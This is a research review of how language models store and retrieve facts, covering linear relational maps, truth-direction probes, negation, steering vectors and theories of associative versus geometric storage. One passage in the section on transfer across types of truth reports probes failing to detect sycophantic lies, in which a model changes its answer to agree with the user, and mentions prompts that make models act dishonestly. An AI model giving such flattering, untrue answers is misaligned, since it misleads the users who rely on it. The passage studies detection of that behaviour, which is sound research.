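The two matrices in this formula are the same for every *b*, and only the weights, cos θ and sin θ, change. So the maps for all additions are weighted sums of a few shared matrices, which the tensor network can represent. About nine weights are enough for the four circles and the steadily increasing part, and the network has ten. Subtraction uses the same matrices with the rotation reversed.

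If the description of "plus 6" also encodes the number 6 as a helix, the network can learn the rule that connects a number to its weights and apply it to a number missing from the operations it was trained on. No comparable rule is known for relations such as "CEO of a company" and "colour of a fruit", and it is unclear what it would mean for another relation to lie between them.

Christ and colleagues did not check whether their network uses this structure. The explanation is incomplete because the dataset includes numbers up to about 200, and GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones. But there is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix in its calculations. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's hidden state with a version of it from the right problem. They measured how much this raised the score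 of the right answer. The table compares the real hidden state with two simplified versions. One keeps only the helix, and the other is a general statistical summary of the same size.

| Calculation | Real hidden state | Helix only | Statistical summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

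Christ and colleagues tested only addition and subtraction, and the helix captures most of what matters for both. Multiplication and division would be a useful further test because the helix does worse than the general summary on them. If the tensor network relies on the helix, it may generate less accurate maps for these operations.

### Numbers far from the others

Most of the arithmetic relations are close together. Forty of the 50 add or subtract a number between 0 and 20, and the other ten use 33, 50, 57, 73 or 100. If the network needs close neighbours, it should do worse on "plus 73" than on "plus 6".

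Christ and colleagues discuss only average scores, but these put some limits on how individual relations scored. Each run held out 12 or 13 relations. The best run averaged 0.991, so its worst held-out relation must have scored at least about 0.88. A random selection of this size has at least a 95% chance of including one of the ten isolated relations, so the network probably handled at least one of them well. In the weakest run, however, a single relation could have failed almost completely without lowering the average below 0.92.

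An isolated number also shares some rotations with numbers far from it. On the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, adding 73 is the same rotation as adding 3 or 13. On the circle with a period of 100, adding 100 is a full turn, the same as adding 0. The network could learn the shared rotations from smaller additions, but it would still have to learn how far "plus 73" moves a number on the largest circle and along the line. Testing each isolated relation separately, with all its close neighbours also left out, would show how much the network depends on density.

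### What happens with random vectors

The researchers also replaced some of the vectors with random ones to find out what the network relies on. In the first experiment, they gave every arithmetic relation a random vector in place of its description. The network still learned its training examples perfectly but did much worse on number pairs it had not seen. Christ and colleagues conclude that it normally uses the meaning of the descriptions rather than treating them as arbitrary labels.

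The result is somewhat surprising, because a label should be enough to identify a relation that appears in training. The drop may occur because meaningful descriptions push the network towards a common rule for all the operations. With random labels, it can fit each operation separately, and these separate solutions need not work for new numbers. The researchers report no figures for the drop, and they measured it on new number pairs, not on held-out relations, where a random vector would provide no information about the operation.

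In the second experiment, each subject and object received its own random vector. Small networks then scored close to zero even on their training examples. This helps explain the compression results because, like the earlier control tasks with random labels, it tests whether the networks can memorise arbitrary pairs. The failure suggests that small networks normally depend on regularities in how GPT-J represents entities.

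### Would a denser sample of ordinary relations help?

A natural next step would be to repeat the test on general facts with thousands of relations instead of 59. The closest evidence comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its output. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate a steering vector from a written instruction, such as one to answer in C or C++ syntax. They trained it on 10 to about 16,000 instructions and tested it on 500 new ones.

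Another language model scored the steered output from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it followed the user's prompt and the instruction. The table shows the results for two sizes of Gemma 2.

| Method | 2B model, instructions seen in training | 2B model, new instructions | 9B model, instructions seen in training | 9B model, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector generated from the instruction alone | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
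| Vector generated from the instruction and the model's hidden states | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Vector trained separately for each instruction | 0.51 | not applicable | 0.63 | not applicable |
| Instruction placed in the prompt | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.09 |

The method in the first row is most like the tensor network, because it produces one fixed result for each description. On the 9-billion-parameter model, its vectors worked as well for new instructions as separately trained vectors did for instructions seen in training, but on the smaller model they did much worse than the separately trained ones.

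For new instructions, each tenfold increase in the number of training instructions raised the score by roughly the same amount. Christ and colleagues' test used 59 relations, which is near the bottom of the range that Sun and colleagues tried, so adding more relations might help there too.

The improvement may be smaller for relational maps. A steering vector has only a few thousand numbers, whereas a relational map has a whole matrix of them. Sun and colleagues' second network also started as a copy of the language model, so it could already interpret written instructions. In a smaller test on the 2-billion-parameter model, starting from random values instead lowered the score for new instructions from 0.62 to 0.58. They also mention that the instructions in their evaluation were very similar in meaning, so some of the new ones may have closely resembled training instructions. The same problem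 limits the result for general facts. Reporting scores by distance from the nearest training instruction would be more informative than a single average.

Other methods avoid generating a relational matrix. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes a probe that requires no training examples because it uses the hidden states of the category names as directions. To sort musicians by instrument, it would use the vectors for "cello", "flute" and "oboe". Such a probe can be applied to a new set of answers without training, but the list of answers does not always identify the relation. For example, the vectors for a list of countries do not distinguish a person's country of birth from their country of citizenship.

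*Activation Oracles* (2025) uses a language model to answer written questions about hidden states. The model generalised to seven classification datasets absent from its training, including one on identifying languages. A written question can specify a relation much more precisely than a list of answers. But the model is highly non-linear and contains information from its own training, so its success does not show that a linear map would work for the same questions.

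A language model can also turn a written description into an internal representation of a task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted *function vectors*, which summarise the activity of selected attention heads, from models as they processed written instructions. Adding these vectors back improved the models' accuracy on the same tasks when the prompt contained no examples. The model still carries out the task with its own non-linear layers, so this method doesn't produce a linear decoder. But the result suggests that descriptions contain more usable information about a new task than the tensor network learned to extract from 59 relations.

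## Can one probe judge facts from relations it was not trained on?

Some probes that judge whether a statement is correct also work on kinds of statement they were not trained on. But most tests hold out a sentence form, a topic or a type of truth, not a relation. A correctness probe also has an easier task than a relational map, which must produce "trumpet" from the vector for Miles Davis. The probe receives the whole statement, "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", or a question with a proposed answer, and returns a probability that it is right. Like the classifiers that name the relation between two entities, it never has to produce the object.

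The usual design multiplies the hidden state *h* at the last token of the statement by a single vector of weights, *w*:

P(correct) = σ(*w* · *h*)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Researchers often call *w* a truth direction. The formula has no term for the relation, so they can apply the same *w* to statements about instruments, capitals or birth years.

Many studies report the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

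### Early results and the problem of negation

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on factual statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the resulting directions generalised across topics and sentence structures, but that the evidence came from specific layers and only from factual statements.

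Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." They found two directions along which true and false statements differ. The difference along the first is the same whether or not the sentence contains "not", while the difference along the second reverses in negated sentences. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two directions, because both fit its training data.

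In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) took pairs of true and false statements, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", and computed the main direction in which their hidden states differ in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on negated statements.

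The failure also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. Its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, but by the middle layers it classified them well. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained the larger share.

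A simple explanation for the reversed scores is that the early layers encode whether the two names are associated. "Paris" and "Australia" are not, so the affirmative sentence is false and the negated one is true. A probe that detects this association could transfer to many relations without any information about what each relation means.

Larger models seem to handle negation better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes transferred to negated statements on six topics. They did so on none for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, the paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold.

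These experiments vary the form of the sentence but keep the relation the same. All six factual tasks in the study by Poulis and colleagues, including those with conjunctions and counting, are about which country a city is in.

### Tests across topics and types of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, came closer to a test on new relations. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five types of statement:

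- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference from two premises
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information"

Each probe scored above 0.95 on new statements of its own type and also worked well on the other four types. Many of these tests probably involved both new entities and new relations, since the statements range from a triangle's sides to Frodo's journey. But the researchers divided the data by type of truth, so the scores do not show how performance depends on the relation.

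The same probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Another dataset used prompts telling the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made false statements the expected ones. A probe trained on that data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth.

Other studies found less transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes failed to transfer when the new task differed markedly from the training task, and probes trained on different tasks had little in common. Combining several probes did not reliably help. The paper concludes that models probably have several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) used more realistic statements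 with two open models and only partly confirmed earlier findings. Generalising to datasets built from a model's own answers remained difficult.

Ying and colleagues argue that failed transfer does not imply separate geometries. Suppose a hidden state contains one feature that marks truth in general and another that marks truth only in geography. A probe trained on geography may rely mainly on the second and then fail on history, even though the general feature is also present there. They support this by showing that one probe trained on all their datasets, including the sycophantic lies, works well on each.

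This shows that one direction can fit all the datasets, but it does not test transfer, because the joint probe was trained on examples from every one of them. A stricter test would train the probe on all but one dataset and score it on the one left out. Training on more varied data may also improve transfer. Poulis and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), whose probes generalised better after training on more than 40 datasets.

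Low similarity between two probes is also weak evidence by itself. Ordinary cosine similarity counts all dimensions equally, including those in which the hidden states hardly vary and therefore cannot affect the probe's ranking. When Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the test data varies along it, similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

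Vicidomini's results are consistent with a mixture of shared and specific directions. On 250 pairs of statements from CounterFact, which covers many relations, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.792 and a full linear probe 0.854. When he mixed in statements from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the single direction fell to 0.638 while the full probe stayed at 0.841. A single direction fitted to varied statements evidently misses information that a more flexible probe can use. He tested the probes on new pairs, but he split the pairs at random and did not hold out whole relations from training.

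He also fitted a separate direction to each category of fact. The similarities between these directions formed much the same pattern in all 14 models he studied, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise. The variation between categories therefore seems systematic, so it is risky to assume that a direction fitted to one relation will suit another.

### One probe trained on four relations

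Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained and tested probes on the same four relations, so their results show transfer to new facts only. The relations were a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label and a book's author. The researchers trained a probe for each of three open models on 2,000 questions, 500 from each relation, and used a test set of about 1,700. They removed test questions from the training data, so the subjects were new within each relation, but an answer such as "BMW" could occur in both sets.

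The study's purpose was different. Gekhman and colleagues wanted to know whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs reveal. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the documented answer if it was missing. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured how often the probe gave the correct answer the higher score:

*K* = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

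One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's own probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs (*K* = 0.375), because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

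The probe beat every score based on the model's outputs for all four relations and all three models. Its average relative gain over the best of these scores was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the documented answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

It is better to compare answers to the same question, because they all concern the same subject and a probe gains nothing by detecting that the subject is famous. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that a probe classifying single statements may be detecting the model's uncertainty, because a model can represent an answer as wrong without encoding the right one.

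Researchers could use their data for a simple test of generalisation by training the probe on three of the four relations, testing it on the fourth, and repeating this with each relation held out in turn. The question set they drew on also has at least 20 other relations, most of which they excluded because the answers were easy to guess or ambiguous.

### Methods that take the relation as text

Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, predict whether a language model knows a fact without using its hidden states. In their simplest test, they write each fact as a sentence and ask the model whether it is true or false. A separate embedding model converts the sentence into a vector, and they train one linear layer to predict from this vector whether the language model answered correctly. Because the method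 needs only the language model's answers, they could apply it to closed models such as GPT-4o.

The table shows accuracy with one of the better embedding models, Linq, on facts from two databases. The baseline always predicts the more common outcome.

| Language model | DBP-100k: baseline | DBP-100k: Linq | YAGO310: baseline | YAGO310: Linq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 73% | 68% | 65% |
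| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 91% | 53% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% | 51% | 60% |

The gains are large on the first database and uneven on the second. Sharma and colleagues split the facts at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so the test set could include new entities but generally not new relations. The samples were small, with about 700 facts from the first database and 1,100 from the second.

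If facts are split at random into training and test sets, a linear layer can score well just by recognising the relation. Suppose GPT-4o-mini answers correctly for 95% of facts about countries and 30% of facts about record labels. The layer could then predict most outcomes from the wording of the relation, without any information about the entities. Comparing it with a baseline that always predicts the most common outcome for each relation would reveal this, and testing on held-out relations would prevent it. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in classifying facts as known or forgotten, because the phrasing of some sentence templates introduced spurious correlations.

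The DEER probe, introduced by Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, has no fitted weights at all. It ranks possible objects for a subject and a relation as follows:

1. Give the language model eight randomly chosen example triples, followed by an incomplete one, such as "(deer, hypernym,", where "hypernym" asks for a broader category.
2. Take the final hidden state at the last token.
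3. Prompt the model to summarise each candidate object in one word, and take the hidden state at the same point.
4. Rank the candidates by the cosine similarity of their states to the state from the incomplete triple.

With OPT-6.7B, an open model, DEER ranked the right object first for 9% of queries about word relations and in the top ten for 35%. LAMA, an older method that uses the model's probabilities for the next word, scored 22% and 36%.

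DEER needs no training for a new entity or relation, so holding one out has no clear meaning. The eight examples come from the database's training set and may use the same relation as the query. The model also processes the written relation through its non-linear layers, as with the activation oracles in the previous section, so DEER's success does not show that a linear map for one relation extends to another.

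### What success on a new relation would show

A correctness probe could transfer to a new relation without any reusable relational map. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way this could happen. They trained small models on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random, so whether the first fact was true helped to predict the second. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but a linear separation between true and false statements appeared only after about 7,500 steps.

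In a simplified version of their model, the network recalls the correct answer and subtracts the stated one. It does the same in reverse for the subject. If all the weights are 1, the statement "The capital of France is Rome" leaves the remainder

(Paris − Rome) + (capital of Italy − capital of France)

The four vectors are at right angles and have length 1, so the remainder has length 2. If the statement names Paris instead, everything cancels and the remainder has length 0. The network then rescales the whole vector to a standard length, which makes its other parts larger for a true statement than for a false one, and a linear probe can detect that difference.

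The comparison could work the same way for any relation, but the researchers trained their models on one relation at a time and left transfer between relations to future work. They present it as only one possible mechanism. If large models do something similar, recalling "Paris" may still depend on a procedure specific to capitals, and that procedure need not be linear. Transfer would then show that the model reuses the comparison, not the recall procedure. This would explain why a correctness probe can work for spouses and authors, even though LREs usually fail to produce names of that kind.

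The general signal may not help the model answer. When Ying and colleagues pushed hidden states along directions specific to one type of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction slightly reduced performance.

The probe may instead detect familiarity, meaning how strongly the model associates the two names. The entity lens similarly measures what the model associates with a name, without using a relation. A probe that detects familiarity would probably struggle with false statements that link strongly associated names, like the errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect.

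A test on new relations should therefore include statements of this kind. Suppose Nora Feld is a well-known musician who was born in Hungary but is now a citizen only of Canada. A probe trained on neither relation should classify "Nora Feld was born in Hungary" as true and "Nora Feld is a citizen of Hungary" as false. A probe that detects only familiarity would give both statements similar scores. Passing this test would show that the signal depends on the relation in the sentence, but the distinction between the two relations would still come from the language model.

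## What internal structure would make transfer possible, and do models have it?

A probe can generalise to new entities if the model stores facts about different entities in a common format. Small models trained on random facts develop such a format, and larger pretrained models show signs of it. But this format is not enough for a probe to decode a relation it was not trained on, which may be why transfer to new relations is much rarer.

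### Storing each fact separately

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat a model's weight matrices as associative memories. Each subject *x* has a random vector *e*ₓ, which contains no information about the subject, and each answer has a random vector *u*. The matrix is a sum with one term per fact:

*W* = Σ *u*(answer for *x*) *e*ₓᵀ

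Multiplying *W* by the vector for Miles Davis gives the vector for "trumpet" plus noise from the other facts. The noise is small because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Nichani and colleagues prove that if every subject has a different answer, a matrix with *d*² entries can store roughly *d*² facts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

They also prove that, with several relations, a one-layer transformer can learn every fact if its number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. It can store the facts in its attention heads or in its multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately.

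One version of the proof uses only attention. The subject contributes the sum of all the answers about it, such as "Paris" and "French" for France, and the relation contributes the sum of all its possible answers, such as "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo". Only "Paris" appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score. This resembles an LRE, with the relation's sum as the anchor and the subject's sum as the subject term. This construction requires that no two relations share an answer, so it could not handle both country of birth and citizenship.

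An LRE that works for new subjects does not rule out this kind of storage. If a model answered from a single matrix *W*, its Jacobian would be *W*, which contains every stored fact. An LRE built from one subject would then work for all the others, even though the facts have nothing in common. A probe trained on example subjects would fail on new ones, because random vectors contain no pattern to learn. A trained probe's success on new subjects is therefore better evidence of a common format.

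Nichani and colleagues also studied the order in which a simplified model learns. With 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the model first learned which answers fit each relation and only later which of those answers was correct for each subject. At the intermediate stage, a model prompted for the capital of France would name a random capital. This behaviour resembles the default answers that language models give about unfamiliar entities.

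### Storing the facts in the subject's vector

Ravfogel and colleagues describe a different arrangement in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. The model learns its subject vectors during training, so each vector can contain the facts about its subject. A small network then selects the fact that corresponds to the given relation.

For example, take two relations, country of birth and citizenship, and give each country a code of two numbers: Hungary (1, 1), Canada (1, −1), Japan (−1, 1) and Brazil (−1, −1). Nora Feld, born in Hungary and now a citizen of Canada, has the vector

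(1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, −1) = (1, 1, 1, −1)

The linear map for country of birth keeps the first two numbers, and the map for citizenship keeps the last two. The citizenship map's matrix has the rows (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The table compares each map's output with the four codes, using the dot product as the score.

| Map | Output for Nora Feld | Hungary | Canada | Japan | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
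| Country of birth | (1, 1) | **2** | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Citizenship | (1, −1) | 0 | **2** | −2 | 0 |

The same two maps work for anyone whose vector has this format. If Paul Brandt was born in Japan and is a citizen of Brazil, his vector is (−1, 1, −1, −1), and both maps give the right answer, though neither was fitted to him.

In the proof, an MLP makes the selection. The relation supplies a number, 1 for country of birth or 2 for citizenship. The MLP computes a penalty for each part of the vector, equal to twice the difference between the relation's number and the part's position. It then replaces each entry *v* in that part with

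max(*v* − penalty, 0) − max(−*v* − penalty, 0)

If the penalty is 0, *v* stays the same, and if it is 2 or more, the result is 0. For citizenship, the first part of Nora Feld's vector becomes (0, 0) and the second stays (1, −1), which is the code for Canada. The MLP contains no facts about her. For any one relation, the MLP acts as a linear map, so an LRE would recover that map exactly.

### How long the vectors must be

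The theorem covers *N* subjects and *R* relations, where each relation matches the subjects one to one with a shared set of *N* answers. It states that a one-layer transformer can give every answer correctly if its vectors have

*d* = 6*R* log₂*N* + 1

numbers and the width of its MLP is proportional to *R* log *N*. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, each answer's code has 72 numbers and each subject's vector has 1,153. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96 numbers to each vector.

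The total parameter count is similar to that of the associative-memory account, because the table of subject vectors now stores the facts and needs a new row for each new subject. The theorem assumes that every subject and relation is a single token and that the vectors can take any values. It proves that a solution exists but does not show that training will find it.

### What small models learn

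To see what training produces, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on up to 65,536 facts, covering 4,096 subjects and 2 to 16 relations. They matched subjects and answers at random. For comparison, they trained the same models with the subject vectors frozen at their random starting values, as in the associative-memory account.

| Result | Learned subject vectors | Frozen random vectors |
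|---|---|---|
| Smallest tested vector size that stored all facts for 16 relations | 128 | 512 |
| Growth in the required size with *N* subjects | Proportional to log *N* | Roughly proportional to √*N* or *N*, depending on the MLP |
| Accuracy of linear maps on new subjects' vectors | Nearly perfect | Chance |

The researchers measured the growth separately, with 8 relations and 128 to 32,768 subjects. It was logarithmic, as the theorem predicts, although the trained models needed far fewer dimensions than the proof uses.

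The last row is unusually clean evidence that a linear map can generalise. The facts are random, so the map cannot rely on spelling, geography or a common answer. No two subjects share an answer within a relation, so both the subject and the object were new to the map. Few tests on pretrained models meet these conditions. The small model itself had learned all the facts, as in the usual probing test.

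The researchers also changed one attribute in a subject's vector, with the smallest change their linear maps allowed. The model's answer for that relation usually changed as intended, and its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same. The model therefore uses the information that the maps extract.

When models too small to store all the facts made mistakes, they often gave the correct answer to a different question about the same subject, such as Nora Feld's country of birth instead of her citizenship. With vectors of 48 numbers and 16 relations, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were of this kind, compared with about 0.4% expected by chance. In a model with frozen vectors and similar accuracy, the share was 39%.

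### Replacing all the facts

The most direct test of whether the selecting network stores facts was to replace the facts and keep the network. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train a model and fit a linear map for each relation.
2. Freeze everything except the subject vectors.
3. Draw new random answers for every subject and relation.
4. Calculate a new vector for each subject, from which the old linear maps would read the new answers.
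5. Test the model without further training.

Ravfogel and colleagues report "substantial" accuracy for models with learned vectors and near-chance accuracy for the comparison models. If the frozen weights stored particular facts, the models with learned vectors would also do no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the network is a general selector, which extracts the requested attribute from whatever the subject vector contains.

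This test used new facts under old relations. After the swap, the citizenship token still selects the same part of each vector, even though every answer has changed. The paper reports no test with an added relation. In the theorem's construction, a seventeenth relation would need another part in all 4,096 subject vectors and another gate in the MLP.

The researchers themselves also wrote the new facts into the vectors, using the maps they had fitted. The experiment therefore shows that the model can read new facts in the right format, but not that it could determine where to put them.

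### Do the accounts conflict in large models?

A pretrained model could use both kinds of storage. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that its early and middle layers look up facts about a name and add them to the subject representation, giving it the structure that Ravfogel and colleagues describe. This would explain why trained probes do better on representations from several layers in than on token embeddings.

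A probe that generalises to new musicians shows that the model has put their instruments into a common format by the probed layer, but the model could still have stored each musician's instrument separately in the weights of earlier layers.

### Could the linear structure be an accident?

Two models can produce identical probabilities from different internal vectors, so a linear map might reflect an arbitrary feature of one model. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) showed in *All or None* that the map cannot be arbitrary in this way under certain conditions.

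A token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state and the token's output embedding. For the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 4), the score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. If we double the first number in every hidden state and halve the first number in every output embedding, the vectors become (6, 1) and (1, 4), and the score is still 10. More generally, we can multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix *M* and adjust the output embeddings so that every score stays the same.

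Let *f*(*s*) be the final hidden state after the subject alone and *f*(*s*, *q*) the final hidden state after the subject and the question. Suppose they satisfy

*f*(*s*, *q*) = *A f*(*s*) + *a*

In the altered model, the same relationship becomes

*M f*(*s*, *q*) = (*MAM*⁻¹) *M f*(*s*) + *Ma*

The matrix and constant are different, but the map is still affine.

Hidden states may also contain parts that don't affect the next-token probabilities, so another model with the same probabilities could distort those parts in any way. The theorem therefore requires the linear relationship to involve only the parts that affect the probabilities. Under this condition, relational linearity holds either in every model with the same next-token probabilities or in none, even if their vectors have different lengths.

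This makes relational linearity a property of what the model predicts. If it holds for instruments, the log odds of "guitar" against "trumpet" after "Jimi Hendrix plays the" are a fixed weighted sum of log odds for the next token after "Jimi Hendrix" alone, plus a constant. In principle, one could check this without seeing the model's internal vectors. This account also fits the finding that LREs work best when the name already evokes the answer.

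The theorem has limited bearing on most probing results. It concerns the final layer, whereas most LREs read a middle layer, which could change without affecting the model's predictions. It also applies only when two models assign exactly the same probabilities to all possible text, which separately trained models will not do. Valer and colleagues found that tense was much closer to linear in Llama than in Gemma. This is consistent with the theorem because the two models make different predictions.

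A model also satisfies the definition, with a matrix of zeros, if it gives the same probabilities for every subject. Valer and colleagues therefore propose a score that detects when a model's answers hardly vary. Marconato and colleagues do not explain why linearity arises. They note that models show some parallel structure that their theory does not guarantee, and suggest that the architecture or training procedure may make it more likely.

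### Moving a relation between prompts

The geometric account requires a relation signal that works with many subjects. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, looked for such a signal in four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, using eight kinds of prompt, including prompts about capitals, languages, plurals and chemical symbols.

The method is activation patching. In one test, the model processes a prompt about the language of Japan, and the researcher copies the hidden state at the last token into a prompt about the capital of France. The possible answers have different meanings:

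- "Paris" means that the copied state had no effect.
- "French" means that it carried the relation, which the model applied to France.
- "Japanese" means that it carried the complete answer.

At each model's best layer, 79% to 86% of the answers were of the second kind, and at most 11% copied the other prompt's answer. The table shows the layer at which transferring the relation, or the entity, first worked more than 40% of the time at two tested layers in a row.

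| Model | Number of layers | Relation | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation therefore affects the last token in much earlier layers than the entity does. In early layers, information about the entity is available at the entity's own position. Copying the hidden state there changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, compared with about 2% for copying the state at the last token.

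Other studies also found relation information near the end of the prompt. In GPT-2-XL, *Relation Also Knows* (2024) replaced the relation with a wrong one and then restored the original hidden states one at a time. Restoring the state at the last token had by far the largest effect. Popovič and Färber cite *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) as evidence that relation information there can be separated from the subject and moved to another prompt.

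These results are good evidence that models reuse a relation signal across entities. However, the answers to "capital" and "language" prompts are different kinds of word, so the signal in this example might only mean "answer with a language". The swapped anchors in LREs had the same ambiguity. A harder test would be to copy the state between prompts about a country's capital and its largest city, where both answers are cities. As with function vectors, even success on that test would not show that a linear map can compute the answer.

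### Do particular attention heads serve a relation?

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for a model without an MLP, in which each relation has its own attention head that copies the corresponding part of the subject's vector. Pretrained models need not have this arrangement, but their attention heads do carry information about the relation.

Popovič and Färber's probe was about 90% accurate when given each attention head's contribution separately, but 75% to 87% accurate when given the full state at the same point in the attention layers. The probe's precision on a relation was also linked to how concentrated its evidence was in particular heads. Popovič and Färber note that this concentration is a property of the trained probe, not of the model. It does not show that removing those heads would stop the model from answering.

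### Reversed facts and chains of relations

A bilinear model would share more structure between relations. It scores a fact as

score = *s*ᵀ*Ro*

where *s* and *o* are the vectors for the subject and object, and *R* is the relation's matrix. The score is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. Because *s*ᵀ*Ro* = *o*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*s*, transposing the matrix gives the reverse relation. A system that had learned "is the capital of" could therefore use the same matrix to answer questions about which city is a country's capital.

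Researchers have long used related formulas to fill gaps in databases of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that standard transformers have no built-in operation that multiplies three vectors in this way. For random facts, one common version of these formulas may need a number of terms proportional to *NR*, far more than the *R* log *N* dimensions in their theorem. The tensor network of Christ and colleagues has a similar structure, because its output is linear in both the subject and the description of the relation. It stores 47 relations compactly, which shows that such a structure can work with GPT-J's vectors but doesn't show that GPT-J uses one.

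The geometric account does not imply that a model that stores a fact also stores its reverse. Nora Feld's vector contains the code for Canada, but Canada's vector need not contain anything about her. In the small models, an entity also has separate vectors as a subject and as an answer. Ravfogel and colleagues drew every relation at random, so their experiments do not test reversal.

Chains of relations, such as the mother of someone's wife, are also harder to compute in the geometric account. In Paccanaro and Hinton's system, a relation's matrix returns another entity's vector, so one can multiply it directly by the next matrix. The selector in the geometric account returns only a code for the wife, so the model must look up her own vector before it can find her mother.

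Ravfogel and colleagues tested chains of up to four relations on models with 2,048 subjects. Models that wrote out each intermediate answer were almost perfect with up to 16 different relations. When the models had to answer directly, accuracy fell sharply for longer chains and more relations.

### What the accounts predict for new entities and relations

The table applies each account in its simplest form, where the facts are unrelated to one another.

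| Case | Each fact stored separately | Facts stored in the subject's vector |
|---|---|---|
| New to the probe, known to the model | A trained probe fails before the model looks up the fact but may succeed afterwards | A trained probe succeeds |
| Entity unknown to the model | The model has no stored answer and may give a common one | The selector works only if the vector already contains the fact |
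| Relation new to the probe, known to the model | Other relations' facts do not help | The vector contains the answer, but other relations' maps do not show where |
| Relation new to the model | The model must store a new fact for every subject | Every subject's vector needs a new part |

The third row helps explain why probes generalise to new entities much more often than to new relations. In the worked example, someone who knows only the map for country of birth can apply it to any number of new people, but can't tell from it that citizenship is in the last two numbers.

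Real relations, however, are correlated. A person's country of birth is closely connected to their native language, for example, so a model could save space by letting the two facts share part of the vector. A map for one would then often help recover the other, which could explain the property extractors that Christ and colleagues describe. Ravfogel and colleagues expect the best arrangement for real facts to reflect such connections, but their random data contain none.

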